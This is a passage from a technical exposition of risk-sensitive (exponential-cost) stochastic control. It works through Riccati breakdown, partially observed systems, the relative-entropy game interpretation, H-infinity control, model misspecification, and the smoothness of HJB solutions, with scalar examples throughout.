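exp(θC) = exp(θV(0,x)) · exp((θ/2)∫(u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*) dt) · Z,

where Z = exp(θ∫XᵀΠF dW − ½θ²∫|FᵀΠX|² dt).

For positive θ, the middle factor is 1 under the candidate policy and at least 1 under any other control. If Z has mean 1 under every control, then the expected exponential cost is exp(θV(0,x)) under the candidate policy and no lower under any other.

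The identity also explains the extra term θΠFFᵀΠ in the Riccati equation. In the expected-cost problem, ∫XᵀΠF dW has mean zero and drops out. Its exponential has a mean above 1, and the extra term supplies the correction −½θ²∫|FᵀΠX|² dt that brings the mean back to 1.

Z is a positive local martingale, so its mean can fall below 1, as the verification section showed. The 2012 sketch uses Z to change the probability law without checking that its mean is 1 for every control. If a control has a finite certainty equivalent, then some multiple of ∫|u|² dt has a finite exponential moment, because the cost includes the control effort. The state depends linearly on the control and the noise, so a small multiple of the largest |X|² also has a finite exponential moment. Novikov's condition, a standard test for exponential martingales, then holds on each of a finite number of short intervals, so Z has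 mean 1.

The fourth condition of the verification theorem, uniform integrability, follows from the same identity. The process M in that theorem equals a positive martingale times a nondecreasing factor, so its value at any stopping time is at most the conditional expectation of exp(θC). The conditional expectations of a single integrable variable are uniformly integrable. Quadratic growth of V does not prevent uniform integrability here as long as Π remains finite.

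### A scalar example

Let A = 0, B = Q = R = F = 1 and M = 0. The controller pays for distance from the target throughout the run, but not for the final position. With s = T − t for the time remaining, the Riccati equation is

dΠ/ds = 1 − (1 − θ)Π², with Π = 0 at s = 0.

For θ < 1, the solution is tanh(ks)/k with k = √(1 − θ). It approaches 1/k as the time remaining grows, and this limit gives the stationary policy for long runs. At θ = 1, the squared term vanishes and Π = s. For θ > 1, the squared term is positive, so Π grows faster as it gets larger. The solution is then tan(ks)/k with k = √(θ − 1), which becomes infinite at ks = π/2.

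The certainty equivalents below are for a run of length 1 that starts on the target. The last two columns give the horizons at which the certainty equivalent becomes infinite under the optimal policy and with no control.

| θ | Π at one unit to go | Certainty equivalent | Breakdown horizon, optimal policy | Breakdown horizon, no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.628 | 0.195 | none | none |
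| 0 | 0.762 | 0.217 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.232 | none | 2.22 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 | none | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.557 | 0.308 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.479 | 0.465 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

For θ = 2, Π is simply the tangent of the time remaining, and it becomes infinite at π/2.

### Why no policy survives beyond that horizon

An infinite Π might only mean that the quadratic guess has failed and that some other, perhaps nonlinear, policy still has a finite cost. In this example that is impossible. For θ = 2 and any horizon s below π/2, the completed square shows that no control has a certainty equivalent below

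½x² tan s − ½ log cos s.

Now suppose the run lasts π/2 or longer. The running cost is never negative, so the total cost is at least the cost over the first s units of time. The bound therefore applies for every s below π/2, and it tends to infinity as s approaches π/2. This happens even when the run starts exactly on the target, because of the logarithm.

The first condition of the verification theorem fails because no finite φ of this form satisfies the equation on all of [0,T]. A careless calculation can miss this, because the formula tan s still gives a finite value, −2.19, with two units of time to go. The resulting "policy" drives the state away from the target at a rate more than twice its current distance, and the "cost" is negative.

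The expected exponential cost can be infinite because of the tails of the state's distribution. The density of a normal variable x with variance v falls like exp(−x²/(2v)), while a quadratic cost ½ax², multiplied by the risk-sensitivity parameter θ and exponentiated, grows like exp(θax²/2). The average is finite only if θav < 1. A longer run increases a, and it also increases v because noise spreads the state over time.

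Feedback can delay breakdown because it keeps the state from spreading. A schedule of commands fixed in advance shifts the distribution of the state without narrowing it, so it cannot delay breakdown. Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, study such schedules in discrete time. Their condition for a well-defined problem compares 1/(θσ²) with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how the noise feeds into the cost, and it does not involve the commands. In the scalar example, every fixed schedule breaks down at the horizon in the last column of the table.

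With feedback, the limit on θ for a given horizon T is 1 + π²/(4T²), which is 3.47 for T = 1, 1.62 for T = 2 and 1.02 for T = 10. Extending a run without changing θ may therefore cross the limit. Below θ = 1, no horizon causes breakdown, because the benefit of steering outweighs the penalty on variance. In matrix form, the corresponding condition is that BR⁻¹Bᵀ − θFFᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. This is sufficient but not necessary, since a system that returns to the target by itself can tolerate some noise in directions that the control does not reach. For the long-run average cost, Arapostathis and Biswas (2019), in *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, stress the importance of finding the range of θ without breakdown.

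The tangent function also appears in more complicated models. *Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (2025) shows that, when its stability condition fails, one coefficient of the value function stays above a tangent function, so the value is infinite beyond some finite horizon.

### Neurotic and euphoric breakdown

Whittle calls this failure neurotic breakdown. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes based on a book by Whittle, describes it as the point where the decision-maker's pessimism completely overrides the statistics. In the scalar example at θ = 3.4, just before the limit, the optimal gain with one unit of time to go is about 30, compared with 0.76 for a risk-neutral controller.

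In discrete time the gain may give no such warning. The same notes consider a single decision with cost ½(Ru² + S(x − u + w)²), where w is normal with variance Σ, and obtain

u = Sx/(S + R − θΣSR).

The expected exponential is already infinite at θ = 1/(SΣ), before this denominator reaches zero, so they place the breakdown too late. If R, S and Σ are all 1, the true limit is θ = 1, but the formula for u stays finite up to θ = 2 and gives a sensible-looking u = x at θ = 1. A program should therefore check at every backward step that the Gaussian integral converges, and not rely on the gain. With the factor ½ in the cost, as on the Stanford slides, the integral converges only if W⁻¹ − θP is positive definite, where W is the covariance of the next shock and P is the matrix of the cost that follows it.

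A risk-seeking controller (θ < 0) does not have this problem when costs are non-negative, because exp(θC) lies between 0 and 1 and the certainty equivalent lies between zero and the expected cost. Jang notes that the feasibility condition always holds in this case.

It can fail if the cost includes quadratic rewards. Change the sign of Q in the scalar example, so that the controller earns ½x² per unit of time for being far from the origin and still pays ½u² for effort. Then

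dΠ/ds = −1 − (1 − θ)Π²,

and for θ < 1 the solution falls to minus infinity at s = π/(2√(1 − θ)). This horizon is 1.57 for a risk-neutral controller and 1.11 for θ = −1. In a run of length 1.3, the risk-neutral value is finite, but the risk-seeking controller assigns a certainty equivalent of minus infinity to the best it can do. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls this euphoric breakdown. Risk aversion helps in this case: at θ = 1 or above, the solution is finite over every horizon.

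The exponential criterion causes the breakdown, and other ways of penalising risk in linear-quadratic problems avoid it. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) constrains risk instead, which gives an ordinary Riccati equation with Q replaced by Q + 4μQWQ for some μ ≥ 0. The controller still acts more strongly in directions where both the state cost and the noise are large, but the equation has a solution however large μ is. The method requires only that the noise have finite fourth moments, so it also covers many heavy-tailed disturbances for which the exponential criterion is infinite.

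### Noisy observations

So far the controller has seen the state exactly. Suppose instead that it sees only a signal Y with

dY = HX dt + dN,

where N is Brownian noise independent of W. In the expected-cost problem, the Kalman filter computes the conditional mean of X and the covariance of the error, and the controller applies the usual gain to that mean. The two halves of the design are separate, because the filter does not depend on the cost and the gain does not depend on the quality of the measurements.

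Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, solved the problem with the exponential criterion. Earlier work had covered only special cases, and many had thought that the general problem had no controller with a finite number of variables. Their solution replaces the conditional mean with a vector r that follows

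dr = ((A + θPQ)r + Bu) dt + PHᵀ(dY − Hr dt),

P′ = AP + PAᵀ + FFᵀ − P(HᵀH − θQ)P.

At θ = 0 this is the Kalman filter. For other θ the filter contains the cost matrix Q, because the optimal control depends on how each possible state relates to the cost already incurred, which is also unobserved. The solution therefore weights the conditional density of X by the exponential of the past cost. Both are exponentials of quadratics, so the product still has a Gaussian shape, with centre r and covariance P. For a risk-averse controller, r is shifted towards states associated with higher past cost. If only control effort and the final state carry a cost, then Q = 0 and the filter is again the Kalman filter.

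The optimal control is u = −R⁻¹BᵀSr, where S solves a second Riccati equation that contains P. The gain therefore depends on the measurements and the filter depends on the cost, so the usual separation between estimation and control fails. In *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System*, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan take the filter as given and derive the same control by completing the square.

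This may seem to contradict Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, where modified versions of separation and certainty equivalence still hold. The two results agree once one rewrites the gain. A little algebra shows that S = Π(I − θPΠ)⁻¹, where Π is the solution for a fully observed state, so

u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx̌, with x̌ = (I − θPΠ)⁻¹r.

The controller keeps the gain it would use with perfect information and applies it to an altered estimate x̌, which depends on both past and future costs. *iRiSC* (2021) describes the underlying principle in terms of "stress", which combines the cost with a penalty for improbable noise. The controller can optimise over the unknown quantities and over its own actions in either order, so one recursion can handle the past and another the future.

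The alteration can be large. In the scalar example with H = 1 and θ = 0.4, P and Π are both about 1.29 in the middle of a long run, and x̌ = 3r. The controller therefore acts as if the state were three times as far from the target as the filter indicates. For θ above 0.5, the equation for S has no solution over long horizons, whereas with perfect information the limit was θ = 1. Poor measurements thus lower the maximum risk aversion for which the problem has a solution.

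### Steering the spread of the state

Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, replace the terminal cost with a constraint on the final state's covariance. The state starts from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ₀, and at time 1 it must have covariance Σ₁. They derive a linear policy u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx, where Π satisfies the risk-sensitive Riccati equation. The final value of Π is unknown and must be chosen so that the state reaches covariance Σ₁.

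When θ = 0 and the noise enters through the same channels as the control, with FFᵀ = BR⁻¹Bᵀ, this choice reduces to a quadratic matrix equation with an explicit solution. There is no closed form for other θ. Cherian and colleagues keep the assumption about the channels and use the implicit function theorem to prove that, for every θ in some interval around zero, the equations have exactly one solution close to the risk-neutral one. The theorem does not give the width of the interval, and they describe the extension to all θ as ongoing work. In their numerical solutions for a point mass pushed by a noisy force, with θ from −1 to 1, the state spreads out less on the way as θ increases.

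A scalar case shows why the closed form disappears. Let A = Q = 0, B = R = F = 1, Σ₀ = 1 and Σ₁ = ½. For θ = 0, solving one quadratic equation gives a gain that rises from 0.63 to 1.73. For θ = 1, the Riccati equation says that Π is constant, and its value k must satisfy

e^(−2k) + (1 − e^(−2k))/(2k) = ½.

The solution is k ≈ 1.13, which one can only find numerically.

The same case casts doubt on whether these equations give the optimal policy. At θ = 1, the constant gain has a certainty equivalent of 0.646, including the randomness of the starting state. The risk-neutral policy reaches the same final covariance with a lower certainty equivalent of 0.572. The likely cause is that leaving the final value of Π free amounts to enforcing the constraint with a quadratic penalty on the final state. In the expected-cost problem, this penalty doesn't affect which policy is best, because its mean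 is the same for every policy that ends with covariance Σ₁. In the exponential problem, it becomes a factor multiplying the exponential of the remaining cost, and can change which policy is best. The theorem establishes that the equations have a locally unique solution, but establishing optimality for θ ≠ 0 would need a different argument and probably different equations.

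## Risk aversion as a game against a disturbance

Jacobson noticed that the controller for the LEQG problem also solves a game in which an opponent pushes the state in place of the noise and is penalized for every push. Biswas and Borkar credit Jacobson with finding this connection first. The connection also holds for nonlinear dynamics and non-quadratic costs, because it follows from a general formula that turns the exponential certainty equivalent into a worst-case expected cost.

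### The worst-case law

Let P be the probability law in the controller's model and Q any other law. The relative entropy

H(Q|P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)]

measures how far Q departs from P. Here dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each outcome. Relative entropy is zero when Q = P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under P. For θ > 0,

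(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θC)] = sup_Q { E_Q[C] − (1/θ)H(Q|P) }.

On the right-hand side, an opponent chooses Q to raise the expected cost and incurs a penalty of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy. Risk aversion under P is therefore equivalent to risk neutrality when this opponent chooses the probability law.

To prove the formula for a bounded cost, define a law Q* by dQ*/dP = exp(θC)/E_P[exp(θC)], so that costly outcomes become more likely. For any Q with finite relative entropy, write dQ/dP as dQ/dQ* times dQ*/dP, take logarithms and average under Q:

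H(Q|P) = H(Q|Q*) + θE_Q[C] − log E_P[exp(θC)].

Dividing by θ and rearranging gives

E_Q[C] − (1/θ)H(Q|P) = CE_θ(C) − (1/θ)H(Q|Q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the supremum is CE_θ(C) and Q* is the only law that attains it. According to *Robust mean field control* (2026), which uses the same duality, an upper bound on the cost is enough.

The earlier gamble costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 60 with probability 0.05. At θ = 0.05, Q* raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.05 to about 0.45. The expected cost under Q* is 29.84, and subtracting the opponent's penalty of 13.85 gives 15.99, the certainty equivalent found before.

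If the cost is normal with mean m and variance v, Q* has the same variance but mean m + θv. The opponent's penalty for this change is θv/2, so the certainty equivalent is m + θv/2, halfway between the original mean and the worst-case mean. For the skewed gamble, it is less than halfway from the original mean to the worst-case mean.

### Girsanov's theorem

In a diffusion, the random outcome is a whole path of the Brownian motion W. Over a short time h, the increment of W is normal with mean 0 and variance h. Multiplying its density by exp(w·ΔW − ½|w|²h) gives a normal density with mean wh and the same variance. The relative entropy of the new density with respect to the original is ½|w|²h.

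Girsanov's theorem extends the calculation to whole paths. Let w(t) be a process that depends only on the past, and let

Z = exp( ∫₀ᵀ w·dW − ½∫₀ᵀ |w|² dt ).

If Z has mean 1 under P, it defines a new law by dQ = Z dP. Under Q, the process W̃(t) = W(t) − ∫₀ᵗ w ds is a Brownian motion. Substituting dW = w dt + dW̃ into the state equation gives

dX = (b + σw) dt + σ dW̃.

The new law therefore adds a drift σw and leaves the noise intensity alone. Its relative entropy is

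H(Q|P) = ½E_Q[∫₀ᵀ |w|² dt],

because the dW̃ term in log Z averages to zero. *A variational characterization of the risk-sensitive average reward for controlled diffusions* (2019) obtains the corresponding rate of relative entropy per unit of time by dividing the entropy over a short interval by its length.

If Brownian motion is the only source of randomness, every law with finite relative entropy comes from some w. The opponent's choice of a law is then a choice of w, at a price of |w|²/(2θ) per unit of time:

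CE_θ(C) = sup_w E_Q[ ∫₀ᵀ (ℓ − |w|²/(2θ)) dt + g(X(T)) ].

Anugu and Pang (2026), in *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis*, use this formula with θ = 1 and stress that it requires little of the cost. If the control depends on past noise, the opponent's push changes the control as well as the state. A feedback policy includes this effect automatically because it reacts to the actual state.

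### The Isaacs equation

Now let the controller minimise this expression over u while the opponent maximises it over w. Both face an ordinary expected cost, so the derivation of the ordinary HJB equation applies with drift b + σw:

V_t + inf_u sup_w{ LᵘV + (σw)·∇V + ℓ − |w|²/(2θ) } = 0, with V(T,x) = g(x).

This is an Isaacs equation, the counterpart of the HJB equation for two players with opposite aims. The terms in w form a concave quadratic. Its maximum is at

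w* = θσᵀ∇V,

where it equals (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|². Substituting this value gives the risk-sensitive HJB equation again. The price on variance in that equation is thus the opponent's profit from the best push.

The verification theorem leads to the same w*. Under the optimal policy, the theorem's process M satisfies dM = θM(σᵀ∇V)·dW, so M(T)/M(0) has the form of Z with w = w*. This ratio also equals exp(θC) divided by its mean, which is the density of the worst-case law.

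In the scalar linear-quadratic example, V_x = Πx. At θ = 2, with x = 1 and one unit of time left, Π = 1.557. The control is −1.557 and the worst push is 3.115, so under the worst-case law the state moves away from the target at speed 1.557.

With jumps, the opponent changes the jump rate instead of adding a drift. Raising the rate from λ to λ′ incurs a penalty of (λ′ log(λ′/λ) − λ′ + λ)/θ per unit of time, and the opponent's best choice is λ′ = λ exp(θΔ), where Δ is the resulting rise in V. In the earlier example, accidents occurred at a rate of 0.1 per hour and raised V by 50, with θ = 0.05. The worst-case rate is 1.22 per hour, which gives an expected rise in V of 60.9 per hour. Subtracting the penalty of 38.5 leaves the exact charge of 22.4.

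### Who moves first

The supremum over w is inside the infimum over u, so the opponent sees the control before choosing the push. This order matters only when σ depends on u. Suppose dX = u dW, where u is 1 or −1, and the cost is the final position X(T). Changing the sign of u does not change the distribution of X, so every policy has certainty equivalent x + θ(T − t)/2. The game has the same value when the opponent moves second. If the controller moved second, it could see each push and choose the sign of u that makes the push lower X. The opponent would then do best not to push, and the value would be x. A real controller cannot see the next noise increment before acting, so this value is too low.

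Fleming (2006), in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, also distinguishes the upper value, where the opponent moves second, from the lower value. The two values are equal when σ does not depend on u, because the terms in u and w then separate.

### Breakdown as a win for the opponent

The game also explains why the certainty equivalent can become infinite. In the scalar example, switch the motor off, start on the target and let the opponent plan the path x(t) = a sin(πt/(2T)). The push needed is the derivative of x, and the opponent's profit without noise is

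∫₀ᵀ (½x² − w²/(2θ)) dt = ¼a²T(1 − π²/(4θT²)).

The profit is positive if T exceeds π/(2√θ). For θ = 2 this threshold is 1.11, the horizon in the last column of the earlier table. Making the path ten times as large then multiplies the profit by a hundred, so the opponent's profit has no upper limit. Noise only increases the expected cost, so the certainty equivalent is infinite too.

Feedback makes a displacement harder to maintain. Under the optimal policy and the worst-case push, the combined drift is (θ − 1)Πx. The state still returns towards the target when θ is below 1, the control and the push cancel exactly at θ = 1, and the push is stronger above 1. Even then, a large push becomes worthwhile for the opponent only over a long enough horizon, so breakdown at θ = 2 occurs only at a horizon of 1.57.

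In discrete time, the opponent's problem also explains why a formula for the control can look sensible after breakdown. In the earlier one-step example, the opponent chooses w to maximise ½S(x − u + w)² − w²/(2θΣ). If θSΣ is greater than 1, this expression curves upwards in w and has no maximum. Setting its derivative to zero then gives the minimum, which is the opponent's worst choice, so the resulting u is meaningless. The eigenvalue condition of Lleo and Runggaldier excludes the same failure in their investment problem.

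### A cooperative disturbance

When θ is negative, dividing by it turns the supremum into an infimum:

CE_θ(C) = inf_Q { E_Q[C] + (1/|θ|)H(Q|P) }.

The second player now also wants a low cost, so it incurs its penalty for helping the first player rather than harming it. For the gamble at θ = −0.05, the law it chooses lowers the probability of a cost of 60 from 5% to 0.34%, and the certainty equivalent is 5.96.

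When θ is negative, the formula w* = θσᵀ∇V still holds, but the disturbance pushes towards lower cost. In the scalar example at θ = −1, with x = 1 and one unit of time left, the control and the disturbance are both −0.628, while the risk-neutral control is −0.762. The risk-seeking control is smaller in magnitude because it is chosen as if the noise will also push the state towards zero. Jacobson's paper covers both signs of θ and matches the risk-averse controller to a noncooperative game and the risk-seeking controller to a cooperative one.

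### Small noise and high risk aversion

The game so far still contains the noise W̃. To remove it, replace σ with √ε σ and θ with θ/ε, and let ε tend to zero. The noise becomes weaker while the controller becomes more averse to it. The HJB equation is then

V_t + inf_u{ b·∇V + (ε/2) tr(σσᵀD²V) + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|² } = 0.

The two changes cancel in the variance penalty, but the second-derivative term vanishes in the limit. This leaves the Isaacs equation of a deterministic differential game with dynamics dx/dt = b + σw, in which the opponent incurs a penalty of |w|²/(2θ) per unit of time.

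Both changes are necessary because rare paths have exponentially small probabilities. The probability that weak noise acts like a given push w is roughly exp(−∫|w|²dt/(2ε)), and the criterion multiplies this by exp(θC/ε). As ε shrinks, the path with the largest value of θC − ½∫|w|²dt dominates the average, and dividing that value by θ gives the opponent's payoff. If the risk parameter stayed fixed at θ instead of growing as θ/ε, the rare paths would have no effect in the limit, leaving the ordinary noise-free control problem.

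A one-step example shows the same limit. With θ = 1, the cost is 60 with probability exp(−50/ε) and 5 otherwise. The certainty equivalent is 14.7 at ε = 10, 10.16 at ε = 2, and 10.007 at ε = 1. As ε → 0 it tends to 10, the larger of 5 and 60 − 50. The expected cost tends to 5, while a controller who planned for the worst outcome regardless of its probability would use 60. Fleming calls this worst-case approach "ultraconservative" and the limiting criterion a modified min-max.

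Fleming's theorem for diffusions states that the risk-sensitive value function converges to the upper value of the game, uniformly on bounded sets. The theorem assumes a compact set of controls and costs that are bounded and have bounded derivatives. Under these assumptions V has bounded slope, so capping |w| at a high enough level does not change the value.

Quadratic costs violate these assumptions, but we can solve that case directly. θ and the noise enter the Riccati equation only as the product of θ and the squared noise, which does not change with ε. The policy is therefore the same for every ε, and only the constant term in V shrinks with ε. At θ = 2, x = 1 and one unit of time left, V = 0.779 + 0.308ε. This is why Jacobson could find an exact match with a deterministic game without taking a limit.

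In *Inverse Optimal Controller Design for Strict-Feedback Stochastic Systems with Exponential-of-Integral Cost*, Tang and Başar name Fleming and McEneaney (1992) among those who established the relationship between risk-sensitive control and differential games. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) cite James (1992) for nonlinear diffusions. *Connections between stochastic control and dynamic games* (Dai Pra, Meneghini and Runggaldier, 1996) starts instead from the duality with relative entropy.

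### H-infinity control

An engineer may have no probability law for a disturbance at all. H-infinity control then seeks a guarantee of the form

∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |w|² dt for every disturbance w,

for a system that starts at rest. Here z is a list of quantities that should stay small, such as the tracking error and the control effort. The number γ limits how much the system can amplify a disturbance. (For a linear system over an infinite horizon, the smallest such γ is the H-infinity norm, the largest amplification at any frequency.)

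Moving everything to one side and halving gives

sup_w ∫₀ᵀ (½|z|² − ½γ²|w|²) dt ≤ 0.

This is the opponent's payoff in the deterministic game, with ℓ = ½|z|² and θ = 1/γ². A controller satisfies the guarantee if no disturbance, starting from rest, gives the opponent a positive payoff. The tightest achievable guarantee has the smallest γ and therefore corresponds to the largest θ without breakdown.

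In the scalar example, z consists of x and u. The breakdown limits found earlier give the smallest γ² for each horizon:

| Horizon | Best feedback | Motor off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 40.5 |

Feedback improves the guarantee only modestly over a short horizon. Without control, a small steady disturbance can move the state far away over a long horizon, while the best feedback keeps γ² below 1 at every horizon.

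Biswas and Borkar trace the link between risk-sensitive and robust control to Glover and Doyle. Fleming and Sheu set the reciprocal of their parameter equal to γ². They point out that H-infinity problems need running costs with quadratic growth, which their own theorems exclude.

The same idea works without a differential equation. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, study systems with finitely many states in which a disturbance can send the system to a state other than the predicted one. Each deviation has a fixed penalty. A controller that observes the state can guarantee a given gain if and only if the game's value function is non-negative everywhere and zero at the rest state. They also build a random version in which a deviation with penalty U has probability proportional to exp(−U/ε), and recover the game as ε tends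 to zero.

### Distrust of the model

Hansen and colleagues use the game to give θ a second meaning. Their decision-maker is not necessarily averse to risk, but suspects that the model P is only an approximation. The opponent is a device for finding out how badly a policy might perform if the truth were some nearby Q. A large θ makes departures from P cheap for the opponent, so it represents strong distrust. (Hansen and colleagues maximise utility, and their θ is 1/θ here.)

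For the investor with exponential utility, the stock had expected return 0.06 and volatility 0.2, and the optimal holding at θ = 0.00001 was 150,000 dollars. The standard deviation of wealth is then 30,000 dollars a year, so w* = −0.3 and the worst-case expected return is 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0. The opponent's penalty for removing the expected return is 4,500 dollars a year, which equals the investor's certainty equivalent. The worst-case expected return is zero for every positive θ, because a more distrustful investor holds less stock.

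Even a century of prices may not settle whether fear of a zero return is justified. Suppose a statistician must decide from T years of prices whether the expected return is 6% or zero, with both equally likely beforehand. By Girsanov's theorem, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is normal with variance 0.09T, and the best test errs with probability Φ(−0.15√T), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 23% after 25 years and still 7% after 100 years. Hansen and colleagues report that Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) used this kind of difficulty in telling models apart to calibrate a plausible amount of distrust.

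Another way to express distrust is to set a limit η on relative entropy and take the worst expected cost over all laws within that limit. Hansen and colleagues show that θ then acts like a Lagrange multiplier: a solution of the limited problem also solves the penalised problem for a suitable θ. In the gamble, suppose the probability of the bad outcome might be as high as 0.1. The law with that probability has relative entropy 0.0207 and expected cost 10.5, and the matching θ is 0.0136.

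The match holds for only one problem at a time. If every cost is five times larger, the same set of laws gives a worst-case expected cost five times larger, but the matching θ falls to 0.0027. Unlike a fixed θ, a fixed set of laws does not make a controller more cautious as the stakes rise. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) compares the long-run versions of these two criteria. The version that limits relative entropy also requires the controller to track how much remains over time, which is an extra state variable that the penalised version does not need.

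### A pessimistic forecast

If the order in which the two players move doesn't change the value, the robust policy is also the best ordinary policy for someone who believes the worst-case law. In the linear-quadratic case, QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes this as a two-step procedure in which the controller solves the same noise-free problem as a risk-neutral controller but uses pessimistic forecasts of the disturbances.

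In the scalar example at θ = 2, starting from x = 1 with one unit of time left, the forecast push starts at 3.115 and falls to zero by the end. A risk-neutral controller given this forecast sets u = −1.557. Of this, 0.762 responds to the current position as usual, and 0.796 prepares for the coming pushes.

The controller must treat the forecast as outside its influence. If it instead assumed that the push was 3.115 times its own distance from the target now, and followed the corresponding formula later, minimising the ordinary expected cost would give u = −3.10. This is because staying near the target would then weaken future pushes. Hansen and colleagues avoid this mistake by adding a second copy of the state, which generates the worst-case disturbances but does not respond to the controller's actions.

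### Can behaviour distinguish risk aversion from distrust?

The variational formula holds for every bounded cost, so a person who trusts P and has risk aversion θ ranks all such costs exactly as a risk-neutral person who distrusts P to the degree θ would. An observer therefore cannot tell from any number of choices among these costs which description is correct.

Distinguishing risk aversion from distrust of the model requires a source of randomness that the person trusts. Suppose one gamble between 5 and 60 depends on a carefully tested roulette wheel and another on an engineer's failure model, and the stated probability of 60 is 0.05 in both. With θ = 0.05, a risk-averse person would pay up to 15.99 to avoid either gamble. A risk-neutral person who distrusts only the failure model would pay up to 15.99 to avoid the gamble based on that model, but only up to 7.75 to avoid the one based on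 the wheel. This test works only if the observer already knows which odds the person trusts.

Even the size of θ can be hard to infer. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* presents a model by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) of how consumers save. Distrust of the income forecast makes them save more, as a precaution, and impatience makes them save less. The two effects cancel exactly along a curve of combinations of distrust and impatience. Hansen and his co-authors fitted the model to US consumption and investment data for 1970 to 1996, but such data cannot determine where on this curve the consumers are. Asset prices can, because distrust changes the price of a claim that pays off in bad times. But they identify only the size of θ, not whether it reflects risk aversion or distrust, since both imply the same prices for the same θ.

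### Model errors outside the game

The interpretation as distrust applies to errors that relative entropy measures well, and many practical errors are not of this kind.

Suppose, for example, that the true noise intensity is 10% higher than in the model. Each observed increment then adds about 0.0097 to the relative entropy, however short the time step. The total is 9.7 after a thousand observations and infinite for a continuous record. Hansen and colleagues state the general result that finite relative entropy allows changes in the drift but not in the volatility. Even a controller with a very high θ can therefore have no protection against underestimated noise.

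The same happens in any direction without noise. If vibration directly affects a cart's velocity but not its position, the opponent can disturb only the velocity. Even a tiny error in the equation that links position to velocity has infinite relative entropy.

Where there is noise, its strength determines the penalty for an error. If the cart's motor delivers only 80% of the commanded speed, the disturbance is w = −0.2u/σ, and the opponent incurs a penalty of 0.02u²/(θσ²) per unit of time. The penalty is a hundred times higher with σ = 0.1 than with σ = 1, because the fault is much easier to detect when the noise is weak. Easy detection is a good reason to ignore the fault if someone has tested the motor, but not if the cart is about to run for the first time.

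An engineer with a specific worry can put it into the model directly. *Structured Uncertainty and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) combines a restricted family of models, whose parameters may vary over time in unknown ways, with unstructured alternatives that are statistically close to them. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) places relative-entropy penalties within the wider class of variational preferences, which allow other penalties on Q. Those other penalties also give games against an opponent, but the resulting criterion is generally not an exponential certainty equivalent.

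The guarantee itself is also limited to expected cost. For every law Q,

E_Q[C] ≤ CE_θ(C) + (1/θ)H(Q|P).

If the true probability of the bad outcome in the gamble is 0.1, this bound is 16.4 at θ = 0.05 and exactly 10.5 at θ = 0.0136, so a larger θ does not always give a better guarantee. A risk-averse controller who also distrusts the model would want a bound on the certainty equivalent under Q. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) notes that the relative-entropy formula does not seem useful for this and replaces relative entropy with Rényi divergence.

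## When the equation has a solution, and what replaces a smooth one

The verification theorem requires a smooth solution of the HJB equation. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, we can find one by guessing its form. Most other problems have no explicit formula for the solution, so we need general conditions under which a smooth solution exists, and a replacement for it when none does.

### A value function with a kink

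Suppose that a cart without noise should end as far as possible from 0. Its speed u can be anything between −1 and 1, effort costs nothing, and the terminal cost is −|x|. The best plan is to drive away from 0 at full speed, so

V(t,x) = −|x| − (T − t).

A cart that starts exactly at 0 can go left or right at the same cost. V is the smaller of the two plans' costs, and it has a kink at 0, where its slope changes from 1 to −1. Since nothing is random, V is the same for every θ.

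If the rail vibrates with intensity σ, the noise carries the cart back and forth across 0, which averages the slopes on the two sides. For a risk-neutral controller with a long time to go, the slope at x > 0 is −(1 − exp(−2x/σ²)), so it passes continuously through zero at the origin. With σ = 0.1, the kink becomes a very tight bend, in which the slope reaches 86% of its full size by x = 0.01.

Noise does not smooth a kink at a point where the noise vanishes. In the example from Dong and Shi mentioned earlier, the controller can either freeze the state or let it move with noise proportional to X. Freezing earns k arctan x per unit of time. Moving has a running cost chosen to keep the certainty equivalent at exactly arctan x, so it is better to freeze when x is positive and to move when x is negative. No path crosses 0, so the noise does not average the slopes there, which are 1 on the left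 and 1 − k(T − t) on the right.

### Conditions for a smooth solution

The usual way to guarantee smoothness is to require noise in every direction. This condition, called uniform ellipticity, means that the eigenvalues of σσᵀ stay above some positive number. Chaintron (2025), in *Existence and global Lipschitz estimates for unbounded classical solutions*, describes the standard theorem for expected costs when the control does not affect the noise. The theorem also requires a compact set of controls and bounded coefficients with bounded derivatives. If the control does affect the noise, smoothness depends on deeper results by Evans and Krylov, and the noise must act in every direction whatever the controller does.

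The exponential criterion adds the term (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|², which is exactly on the borderline of what the standard methods can handle. These methods rely on the gradient terms being small compared with the second-derivative term. If V changes by a fixed amount over a short distance h, its slope is of order 1/h and its second derivative is of order 1/h². A term linear in the slope is then much smaller than the second derivative, but the square of the slope is of the same order.

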